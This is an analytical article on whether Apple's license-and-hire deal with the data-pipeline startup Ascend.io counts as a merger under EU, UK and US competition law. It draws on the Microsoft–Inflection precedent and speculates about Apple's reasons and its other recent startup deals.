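The deal is an acquisition in the loose sense. Levytam's "acquires" is defensible if readers take the word loosely, but Chawake's "buys" is harder to defend, since the only things Apple may have bought outright are some patents. Officials also use "acquisition" loosely. The Commission publishes its entries in a list of "acquisitions", and European Commission (2024) described a similar deal by Microsoft as an acquisition of "certain assets".

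The known facts are compatible with the deal being a concentration but do not establish it, mainly because it is unclear how many people moved to Apple and what they do there.

### The argument for a concentration

The argument has three premises:

1. Control over part of a business is enough for a concentration.
2. A team and the technology it works on can together form part of a business.
3. Apple gained lasting control of such a team and its technology.

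Apple's deal can be a concentration under the EU Merger Regulation even though Apple licensed the code instead of buying it. Article 3 of the regulation, reprinted in the European Commission's *EU Competition Law* (2014), covers a lasting change of control over "the whole or parts" of another business. A buyer can gain this control by purchasing shares or assets, or "by contract or by any other means". Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence, which can come from a right to use the other company's assets.

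The second premise needs more support. The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008), which explains how the Commission applies Article 3, treats assets as part of a business only if they have a market presence and a turnover that can be clearly attributed to them. Suppose a competitor buys the shop's website along with its customer accounts. The website brings in €1,800 a day, so the competitor has gained control of part of the shop's business. If the competitor buys only the till, it has bought a piece of equipment, even though €3,200 passes through the till every day, because customers come for the shop and will pay at a different till.

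Patents and copyrights can meet this standard if they amount to a business with its own turnover. Licenses must be exclusive in at least some territory, and the activity that generates the turnover must transfer with them. Under the notice, non-exclusive licenses cannot be such a business "on their own". That qualification matters here because Apple's license came with employees and patents.

The notice also discusses staff in a passage on outsourcing. If a bank hands its IT department to a service company and the staff will go on working only for the bank, there is no concentration. There can be a concentration if the service company also gets what it needs to serve other customers within a short time. For services, this means know-how, such as "the relevant personnel and intellectual property", and a way to reach the market, such as marketing facilities. The Commission therefore accepted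 in 2008 that people and intellectual property can be the core of a business, but it also wanted the business to have a way to reach customers.

The third premise holds for the patents, because ownership normally counts as lasting. Control by contract has to run for a long time. In the notice's examples, the Commission accepted terms of eight years and of 10 to 15 years, but not three years. Similar considerations apply to licenses, but the length of Apple's license is unknown. The premise is weakest for the staff, because employees in California can usually resign whenever they like.

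The exception for liquidations in Article 3 would not cover Apple. It applies to an official, such as a liquidator, who takes control of a company to wind it up. Apple only received rights from a company that is winding itself up.

### Microsoft and Inflection

The closest precedent is Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, a startup that made the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, and for a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. Inflection remained a separate company under new management and turned to selling AI to businesses.

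The Commission concluded that the Inflection deal was a concentration. According to its statement of 18 September 2024, the deal included everything needed to transfer Inflection's position in the markets for chatbots and for the AI models behind them. Inflection had also announced that it would switch to a different business, so the structure of the market had changed.

The statement does not mention turnover, although the Commission's notice requires it. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was free to use, so the Commission apparently interpreted this requirement loosely and considered Inflection's market position instead. Ascend.io had paying customers, which makes the turnover requirement easier to meet.

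Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar result under a different test. It has to decide whether the buyer gained control of an "enterprise", meaning the activities of a business or part of them. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) applies the UK Supreme Court's distinction between "bare assets", which the buyer could have gathered by hiring people and buying equipment separately, and a working combination with which the buyer can continue the activity. Only a working combination of this kind can count as an enterprise.

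The Supreme Court drew this distinction in a 2015 case about Eurotunnel, the operator of the Channel Tunnel, which had bought three ferries from the bankrupt company SeaFrance. Many former SeaFrance employees came back to run them. The court upheld the finding that Eurotunnel had acquired an enterprise, even though SeaFrance had stopped sailing about seven months before the sale. By the same logic, Apple's deal could still count as an acquisition even though Ascend.io is closing. But Eurotunnel restarted a ferry service on SeaFrance's old route, and Apple has announced nothing comparable.

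In the CMA's view, Microsoft got more than it could have on the open market. The team it received had established projects, shared know-how and its own ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA considered the team and its know-how sufficient even without the license. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA's guidance already allowed for this, but the CMA had never considered such an acqui-hire in practice.

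Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, followed in November 2024. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) called the combination of workforce and intellectual property terms a de facto takeover. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* points out that the authority had until recently thought it could not deal with such cases under merger law.

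So all three authorities called the deal a merger, but it differs from Apple's in several ways:

| | Microsoft and Inflection | Apple and Ascend.io |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Almost all, including two co-founders | "Certain employees", number unknown |
| License | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive |
| Patents | Inflection kept its intellectual property | Ascend.io assigns certain patents to Apple |
| Promise not to sue over hiring | Yes, for a payment | Not disclosed |
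| Similar product at the buyer | Copilot, a chatbot like Pi | None known |
| The startup afterwards | Continued with a different focus | Winding down |

### Four objections

Microsoft raised most of the objections that Apple could raise. One was that the license was non-exclusive, so Inflection kept control of its technology and could license it to anyone. The CMA replied that technology in this field quickly becomes obsolete unless a team with the right expertise keeps developing it. What Inflection kept was therefore worth much less without its team. The same applies to Ascend.io, because pipeline software needs regular changes to keep working with other companies' databases. However, a method like fingerprinting probably becomes obsolete more slowly than an AI model. Apple's position is also slightly stronger than Microsoft's because it can own the patents outright.

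Another objection is that Apple's deal covers only some of the staff. The reasoning on Inflection is of limited help here, because all three authorities relied on most or nearly all of the team having moved. UK law sets no minimum size for an enterprise, and a small group could be enough if it built the company's product. Apple's deal could cover anywhere from three people to nearly everyone.

Another objection to counting such a deal as an acquisition is that employees may refuse an offer or leave later. Microsoft argued that each person had decided individually, that its offers did not depend on how many others accepted, and that some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. The CMA gave less weight to the sequence of contracts than to the result, which was that the core of the team moved to Microsoft. Employees can also resign after a share purchase, yet the buyer is still considered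 to have gained control of the company. The objection is stronger when a deal consists of little besides people, because if they leave, the buyer is left with a license and some patents.

The most serious objection is that no customers are known to have moved to Apple. Microsoft raised the same objection about its Inflection deal, pointing out that none of Pi's users or their data had moved to Microsoft and that it had no plan to move them. The CMA answered that Inflection's former team was continuing the same activity by developing Copilot, so it counted the users Pi had just before the deal as part of what Microsoft had acquired.

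The CMA's reasoning relied on Copilot, a product that Microsoft sells. It carries over if Ascend.io's engineers work on a data pipeline service that Apple sells. If they maintain pipelines for Apple's own use, Ascend.io leaves the market and its customers go to other suppliers. Under the Commission's notice, outsourcing is similarly not a concentration when the transferred staff and assets serve only one customer. The analogy is imperfect because Ascend.io's team, unlike the bank's IT department, already had outside customers, so an authority could argue that the team was capable of serving a market, whatever Apple does with it.

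On the known facts, the case for treating the deal as a concentration is therefore weaker than it was for Microsoft. The missing facts most likely to change this assessment are what share of Ascend.io's engineers joined Apple and whether Apple sells anything they make.

### How the answer changes with the facts

Suppose a startup has 40 employees, 25 of whom develop its product. If Apple hires three of the developers, that is ordinary recruiting, even if they are very good, because the other 22 can keep the product going.

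If Apple hires all 25 developers but acquires nothing else, it may still have acquired an enterprise under the CMA's reasoning. The EU position is less certain, because the Commission's statement on Inflection concerned a team and a license together. Without the license, the developers would have to avoid using the startup's trade secrets and might not be able to continue the same work.

Adding a non-exclusive license removes this obstacle. The license cannot be a business on its own, but it lets the team resume its work. Microsoft made roughly this deal.

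If Apple hires only three developers, adding a license and patents probably still does not make the deal a concentration. Apple would own the patents permanently, which helps meet the requirement that control be lasting. But patents bring in customers or turnover only if someone was already paying to use them. Even if Apple owned every patent the startup had, it could not run the startup's product without the code and the people.

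If Apple bought all of Ascend.io's shares, the deal is clearly an acquisition, because Apple then controls the startup's code, contracts and decisions. This is true however many of the 40 employees stay.

| What Apple gets | Did Apple buy the company? | Is it a concentration under EU law? |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers | No | No |
| All 25 developers | No | Possibly |
| All 25 developers and a non-exclusive license | No | Probably, if they continue the startup's activity |
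| The same, plus patents | No | Probably, with a slightly stronger case |
| All the shares | Yes | Yes |

Ascend.io's deal has the ingredients of the fourth row, but the number of developers could put it closer to the first.

### What Apple's report to the Commission proves

Apple reported the deal under Article 14 of the DMA, which covers only concentrations. But gatekeepers decide for themselves whether a deal falls under the article, and they sometimes report deals as a precaution.

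Apple's lawyers would probably have reported this deal even if they saw only a 10 percent chance that it was a concentration. The report therefore shows only that Apple was not confident enough to leave the deal unreported.

The Commission's position on Inflection makes such caution more likely. Gatekeepers have known since September 2024 that the Commission may treat a hiring agreement with a non-exclusive license as a concentration, so a careful lawyer would report most such deals, including those that involve only a few people.

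### Why the Inflection case ended without an EU review

Inflection's turnover was too low for the deal to need the Commission's approval, and no EU country had received a notification. The Commission therefore turned to Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets countries refer a deal to it if the deal affects trade within the EU and threatens competition in those countries.

In July 2024 the Commission decided that the Inflection deal met these conditions and invited member states to refer it, which seven did. On 3 September the Court of Justice ruled that countries cannot refer deals they cannot review themselves. The case concerned Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, and its purchase of the cancer-test company Grail. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reports that the judges also ruled that the Commission must not encourage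 national authorities to make such requests.

All seven countries then withdrew, and the Commission closed the case one day before its deadline. The Dutch authority ACM said it withdrew because the deal fell below the Dutch thresholds and it did not yet have the power to examine smaller deals.

The Commission's view that the deal was a concentration has therefore never been challenged in court. The Commission gave this view in a few sentences of a public statement and did not explain how hiring and a non-exclusive license fit the turnover requirement in the notice. Another company could still dispute the Commission's view.

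The Inflection deal exceeded Germany's €400 million threshold, but the target must also have substantial operations in the country, and Pi had too few German users. Apple's deal was probably worth far less than that threshold, given how little money Ascend.io had raised.

Countries with the power to examine smaller deals can still refer them to the Commission. Italy did so in 2024 with the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of the software startup Run:ai, which the Commission approved that December. A license-and-hire deal could reach the Commission by the same route if it is a concentration and meets the other conditions for a referral.

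### The US position

The Clayton Act, the main US law on mergers, prohibits purchases of shares or assets that may substantially reduce competition. US merger law does not use the EU's concept of a concentration. The Act sets no minimum deal size, so the authorities can challenge even a small deal. But companies have to report a deal in advance only if it is worth more than about $134 million, the threshold for 2026.

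License-and-hire deals can often avoid this reporting duty. Lawyers generally do not count hiring as a purchase of assets. A non-exclusive license normally does not count either, because the owner can keep using the technology and license it to others. Apple's patent assignment is a purchase of assets, but the patents are almost certainly worth less than $134 million.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce merger law, began reviewing Microsoft's deal with Inflection in June 2024. The review was still pending in March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer. Nvidia later agreed to license technology from the chip startup Groq and hire its leaders, for a reported $20 billion. A few weeks after that, in January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

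Ferguson promised closer scrutiny, but his announcement did not change the legal test. US law required no advance report of a deal the size of Apple's, although the authorities could investigate if they saw a threat to competition.

### A merger need not harm competition

Under Article 2 of the Merger Regulation, the Commission has to approve a concentration unless it would significantly impede effective competition, so calling a deal a concentration does not mean that anything is wrong with it. The Commission has approved more than 99 percent of past mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

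The British decision on Inflection shows how different the two questions can be. The CMA could review the deal because Microsoft and Inflection together had 60 to 70 percent of British visits to chatbot websites, above the required 25 percent. Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points, and the rest came from Microsoft, whose share in this calculation included OpenAI's ChatGPT.

After establishing that it had jurisdiction, the CMA found no realistic prospect of a substantial reduction in competition. Pi had failed to gain or keep many users. Competitors did not see its main distinction, emotional intelligence, as a serious threat because they could copy such features if customers wanted them. The CMA therefore cleared the deal without a longer investigation.

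| Authority | Was it a merger? | Could the authority review it? | Did it find harm to competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | No, after the referrals were withdrawn | Did not decide |
| CMA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bundeskartellamt | Yes | No, too little business in Germany | Did not decide |

Close cooperation between two companies can also fall outside merger law. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*.

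The EU changed its rules on harm to competition in 2026 but kept its test for a concentration. The Commission published draft Merger Guidelines for comment in April and adopted the final version on 7 December. They apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027 and include guidance on killer acquisitions for the first time. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines*, the new text was to replace its two existing sets of guidelines, one on mergers between competitors and one on other mergers. It was not due to replace the 2008 notice that explains what a concentration is.

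The new guidelines will not apply to Apple's deal with Ascend.io, which Apple reported in June 2026 under a different law. Even if they did, harm would be difficult to show, because Apple had no competing product and Ascend.io's customers have several other suppliers. Those customers do lose one supplier, but if Ascend.io would have closed anyway, the deal did not cause that loss. An authority would then have to compare the market after the deal with a market in which Ascend.io no longer existed.

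## What Apple may want from the deal

Apple has not publicly explained why it wanted Ascend.io's staff and technology, although it had to give a reason in its confidential report to the Commission. Apple is normally silent about such deals, so its silence about this one is not a sign of a secret product. When reporters asked about the AI startup DarwinAI in 2024, Apple answered that it "buys smaller technology companies from time to time" and did not discuss its plans, according to Fortune (2024).

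Outsiders can only guess at Apple's reasons from what Ascend.io sold and what else Apple has bought. Apple may want to manage its own business data, prepare data for AI models, hire experienced engineers, or add features to products such as Siri. These reasons can overlap, since the same engineers could do several of these jobs.

### Managing Apple's own business data

Ascend.io's customers were companies with a lot of data, and Apple is one of the largest such companies. AppleInsider points out that the startup focused on managing company data rather than on consumer products. Bergmann also thinks internal use is likely, because Apple's services and AI models produce enormous amounts of data.

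The App Store alone creates plenty of work for data engineers. It sells apps in about 175 countries and regions, in more than 40 currencies. If a customer gets a refund for an app bought three weeks ago, the refund changes Apple's sales figures, the developer's payment and possibly the tax due. This is the same problem as the shop's corrected marketplace file, on a much larger scale, and Ascend.io designed its change detection to find everything such a correction affects.

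Apple has used a startup's data software internally before. It bought the database company FoundationDB in 2015, withdrew the company's software from public download, and later used it in CloudKit, which stores apps' data in iCloud. Apple made the software open source in 2018.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that Apple already has systems for such work. In 2022, its researchers described Saga, a platform that merges billions of facts from different sources and can update them incrementally. Apple's engineers also developed Comet, an open-source add-on that speeds up Spark. Moving a working pipeline to new software is expensive and can introduce errors, so Apple would need a good reason to replace what it has. But it could add Ascend.io's change detection to an existing system without adopting the whole platform.

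The best evidence for this explanation would be former Ascend.io engineers working on Apple's sales, finance or App Store data. A job posting from one of those teams that mentioned pipelines that detect changes automatically would also support it, but less strongly, because other companies offer similar technology.

### Preparing data for AI models

A language model's training data also comes from a pipeline. In a 2024 paper on its models, Apple described collecting web pages, extracting the text, filtering out unsafe and low-quality material, and removing near-duplicates. It also removed pages that overlapped with common tests, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being any better.

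Ascend.io's lineage records, which track where data came from, could be useful to Apple. If a publisher let Apple train on its articles and later withdrew permission, Apple would have to find every dataset containing those articles, including filtered and combined versions. The records would identify those datasets, and fingerprints would show which parts to rebuild. The records could also help Apple evaluate a model. If a new version scores five points higher, engineers need to know whether the test questions or the training data changed along with the model.

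Apple's earlier deal with WhyLabs, which it reported to the Commission in January 2025, also fits this explanation. WhyLabs made tools to monitor machine learning models and data pipelines, according to 9to5Mac's *Kuzu database company joins Apple’s list of recent acquisitions* (2026). MLex's *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators* describes the WhyLabs deal as one to hire employees.

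Ascend.io built its software mainly for tables in data warehouses, and its method is poorly suited to training data. If Apple keeps its web pages in 1,000 partitions and adds one more, extracting the text takes one new task. Removing duplicates is harder, because a page in the new partition may match a page in any of the others. With Ascend.io's "full reduction", that step would process all 1,001 partitions. Apple could avoid this by keeping an index of the pages it has already seen, but then most of the saving would come from the index.

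Apple may also have less training data to prepare than it used to. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. The announcement weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Apple still needs data to adapt those models to its products and test them.

Apple's accounts contain little evidence of what it wants from the deal, because it does not report its spending on AI separately. Its capital spending rose from about $9.4 billion in the 2024 financial year to about $12.7 billion in 2025, but this includes stores, offices and manufacturing equipment. A more useful clue would be former Ascend.io employees co-writing Apple's papers on its models, especially a paper about processing training data.

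### Hiring experienced engineers

The terms of the deal most directly support the explanation that Apple wanted to hire Ascend.io's engineers, since the right to hire comes first. The engineers had built systems that track changes across very large datasets and had spent more than a year connecting language models to tools, files and safeguards. Apple needs both kinds of work.

Apple has made other deals in which people were clearly a large part of the value. MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition* lists two with one-person companies:

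- Apple reported in October 2025 that it was hiring the only employee of invrs.io and buying certain assets from the company.
- In January 2026 Apple bought Patchflyer, whose owner, Jonathan Ochmann, had created the color grading tool Color.io, and gave Ochmann a job.

Ascend.io's engineers could end up working on something other than data pipelines at Apple. DarwinAI, a startup Apple bought earlier, made AI for inspecting parts in factories. Alexander Wong, a researcher who helped build the company, became a director in Apple's AI group, according to Fortune.

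The patents seem to weaken this explanation, because Apple doesn't need patents to hire people. But they may be a cheap addition that protects Apple from lawsuits, and the license lets the new employees reuse what they built. Neither the patents nor the license shows that Apple plans to use Ascend.io's software.

A bigger problem is that this explanation is hard to disprove. It fits almost any deal that includes job offers and doesn't specify what the engineers will do. It is a real alternative to the other explanations only if it means that Apple wanted good engineers and did not much care about their product.

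If Apple wanted only the engineers, it will probably spread them across unrelated teams and leave the licensed code unused. If they stay together and keep working on pipelines, Apple probably wanted the technology too. The engineers' public career profiles could show which happened, but the articles by Evans, Bergmann and MacTechNews do not name anyone who has moved to Apple.

### Adding features to Siri and other products

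Evans also suggests that Ascend.io's technology might help Siri AI, Apple's redesigned assistant, act on a user's private information. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported in June that Apple could not yet launch Siri AI on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches in the EU.

An assistant faces a problem similar to the shop's. Suppose a user asks when to leave for the airport. The assistant finds the flight in an email, the user's other appointments in the calendar and the driving time in a map service. If the airline then emails a new departure time, any answer or reminder based on the old one is wrong. A fingerprint of the source data could show which stored results are out of date.

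Apple has also put business technology into consumer products before. Vilynx made tools that helped media companies catalog their videos. MacRumors, citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple acquired the company in 2020 to improve Siri.

Still, this is the weakest of the four explanations. Ascend.io's software sent queries to large data warehouses and saved money by not repeating expensive work. A phone holds one person's data, and summarizing a single changed email again takes little computation. The assistant's harder tasks are understanding the request, finding the right email and protecting the user's privacy, and Ascend.io did not specialize in any of these. Its experience with agents is more relevant, but that is mainly a reason to hire the engineers.

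A new feature based on Ascend.io's work would be the clearest evidence, but it could take a long time to appear. Reports that Apple had bought Mobeewave, which turned phones into payment terminals, came out in summer 2020, and Apple announced the corresponding iPhone feature about a year and a half later, in February 2022. The lack of a new feature by the end of 2026 therefore proves little. In the meantime, finding former Ascend.io engineers on the Siri team or on Siri-related patent applications would make this explanation more likely.

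#### How Snowflake explained a similar purchase

In February 2026 the data warehouse company Snowflake announced that it had bought TensorStax, a startup that built AI agents for data engineering. Unlike Apple, Snowflake explained what it wanted the technology for. Snowflake (2026) wrote that TensorStax's tools were already part of Cortex Code, its AI assistant for developers who build data and AI applications. It reported that Cortex Code had gained more than 4,400 users since its launch in November 2025.

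Snowflake also welcomed the TensorStax team and praised its talent, so a buyer can want both the people and the product. But the announcement was partly advertising and gave no price or test results, so it is good evidence of what Snowflake intended but not of how well the technology works.

Snowflake had an obvious reason to publicize the purchase, because its customers build data pipelines and might pay for a better tool. Apple does not sell a comparable platform. Its closest product is FileMaker, a database program from its subsidiary Claris. FileMaker is for building business applications, not for running pipelines across large data warehouses. To compete with Snowflake, Apple would also need salespeople, customer support and connections to other companies' systems.

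The lack of a suitable product makes an internal use more likely than a product for customers. Apple's silence is weaker evidence of this, since Apple often keeps its product plans secret too. It is still unclear whether an internal use would involve business data or AI models.

### Apple's other deals of 2025 and 2026

Apple's other recent deals cover many fields. The table shows six of them alongside the one with Ascend.io:

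| Date | Startup | Field | What Apple gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 October 2025 | Kuzu | Graph database | All shares; right to hire certain employees |
| January 2026 | Animato | Avatars for video chats and tutoring | Right to hire certain employees; non-exclusive license; patent applications |
| 29 January 2026 | Q.ai | AI for audio and for reading facial movements | The company; exact legal form not known |
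| 12 March 2026 | SigScalr | Monitoring of software systems | Certain assets; right to hire certain employees |
| 9 June 2026 | Huxe | Personalized audio briefings | Right to hire certain employees; non-exclusive license |
| 17 June 2026 | Samplab | Editing of audio recordings | Certain assets; right to hire certain employees |
| 30 June 2026 | Ascend.io | Data pipelines | Right to hire certain employees; non-exclusive license; certain patents |

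Most of the dates come from the Commission's list and are probably the days Apple reported the deals. For Kuzu, BetaKit gives 9 October and 9to5Mac gives 10 October. The date for Q.ai is the day Apple confirmed the purchase to the press, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026).

The closest match for the Ascend.io deal is the one with Animato, which Chowdhry (2026), in *Apple*, dates to January 2026. The deal with Huxe had no patent component. In *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»* ("Apple licenses technology from AI audio startup Huxe"), Rechsteiner (2026) points out that it was not a real takeover. Huxe closed its app on 28 May, 12 days before Apple informed the Commission. Its founders had worked on NotebookLM, Google's AI research tool, so their experience may have interested Apple more than the app did.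 Mendes (2026), in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, counts Huxe as at least the fourth AI-related Apple deal disclosed in 2026.

News sites disagree about Apple's deal with Samplab. MacTechNews describes it as a license-and-hire deal like the one with Huxe, but *Apple übernimmt «Ascend.io» und Schweizer KI-Audio-Startup «Samplab»* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that an Apple subsidiary bought certain assets. *Apple rachète Samplab, l'app d'édition audio dopée à l'IA* (Belfiore, 2026) also describes a partial asset purchase. MacRumors contradicts itself about the materials science company PlasmaSolve. Its summary mentions "certain assets", but according to the entry it quotes, Apple will acquire all the shares.

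Apple's deals vary enormously in size, so Q.ai's value, which the Financial Times put at close to $2 billion, does not indicate what Apple paid for its rights in Ascend.io. SigScalr, for example, had between two and ten employees and about $2 million in funding, according to Cult of Mac's *SigLens acquisition targets one of Apple’s biggest headaches*.

### A possible plan for data infrastructure

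Three of these startups made software that customers usually don't see. Kuzu developed a graph database, which stores connections between things, such as who knows whom or which table feeds which. SigScalr made SigLens, an observability tool that collects and searches software's logs and measurements. Ascend.io ran data pipelines. Bergmann treats the SigScalr deal as a sign that Apple wants Ascend.io's technology for internal use too.

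The three products could work together. In the shop, Ascend.io's software would run the sales pipeline, SigLens would store the error messages, and Kuzu would record which reports depend on the website's "amount" column. If someone renamed the column, an engineer could find the error in SigLens and use Kuzu to list every report that needed correcting. WhyLabs could also warn the engineer if the website's sales suddenly dropped to zero.

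But it is often easy to imagine how software tools could work together, and Apple may have wanted each of these for a different reason. Cult of Mac expects SigLens to become part of Xcode, Apple's software for app developers. BetaKit cites suggestions by The Verge that Apple could use Kuzu in FileMaker, in the whiteboard app Freeform or for social features in Apple Music. These are also guesses, but they fit the known facts about as well as a common plan does.

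SigLens was also already open source. 9to5Mac's *Apple acquires observability startup SigScalr* reports that SigLens's developers archived the project after the deal and switched it to a more permissive license. Apple could therefore have used the code without buying anything from SigScalr, which suggests that the employees were an important part of the purchase. According to Cult of Mac, the founder, Kunal Nawale, had spent years working on large-scale data systems at Salesforce.

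Three similar deals are also less remarkable than they seem, because a group that someone picks out after seeing all the deals is weak evidence of a plan. The lists by 9to5Mac and MacRumors, plus Huxe, Samplab and Ascend.io, give 17 Apple deals from 2025 and 2026. If someone sorts them into eight fields, at least one field must contain three or more, because two in each would make only 16. Q.ai, Huxe and Samplab form another group of three because they all work with audio, even though their products have little else in common.

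WhyLabs somewhat strengthens the case for data infrastructure by raising the number of acquisitions to four. Styra, which made software that controls who may do what in cloud systems, could be a fifth. But each addition also broadens the category. If "data infrastructure" includes all software that runs behind the scenes, a large technology company is almost certain to buy some of it.

Besides being delayed, the Commission's list leaves out software that Apple builds itself, subscriptions to other companies' products and engineers it hires one at a time. These may account for most of Apple's data infrastructure. The case for a plan could also be stronger if Apple has made other data deals that aren't listed, or weaker if it has made many more in other fields.

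The deals therefore suggest only that Apple has repeatedly wanted people who know how to build and monitor large data systems. The case for a plan would be stronger if the employees from Kuzu, SigScalr and Ascend.io reported to the same part of Apple. An Apple paper or conference talk about a system that combines their technologies would be even better evidence.
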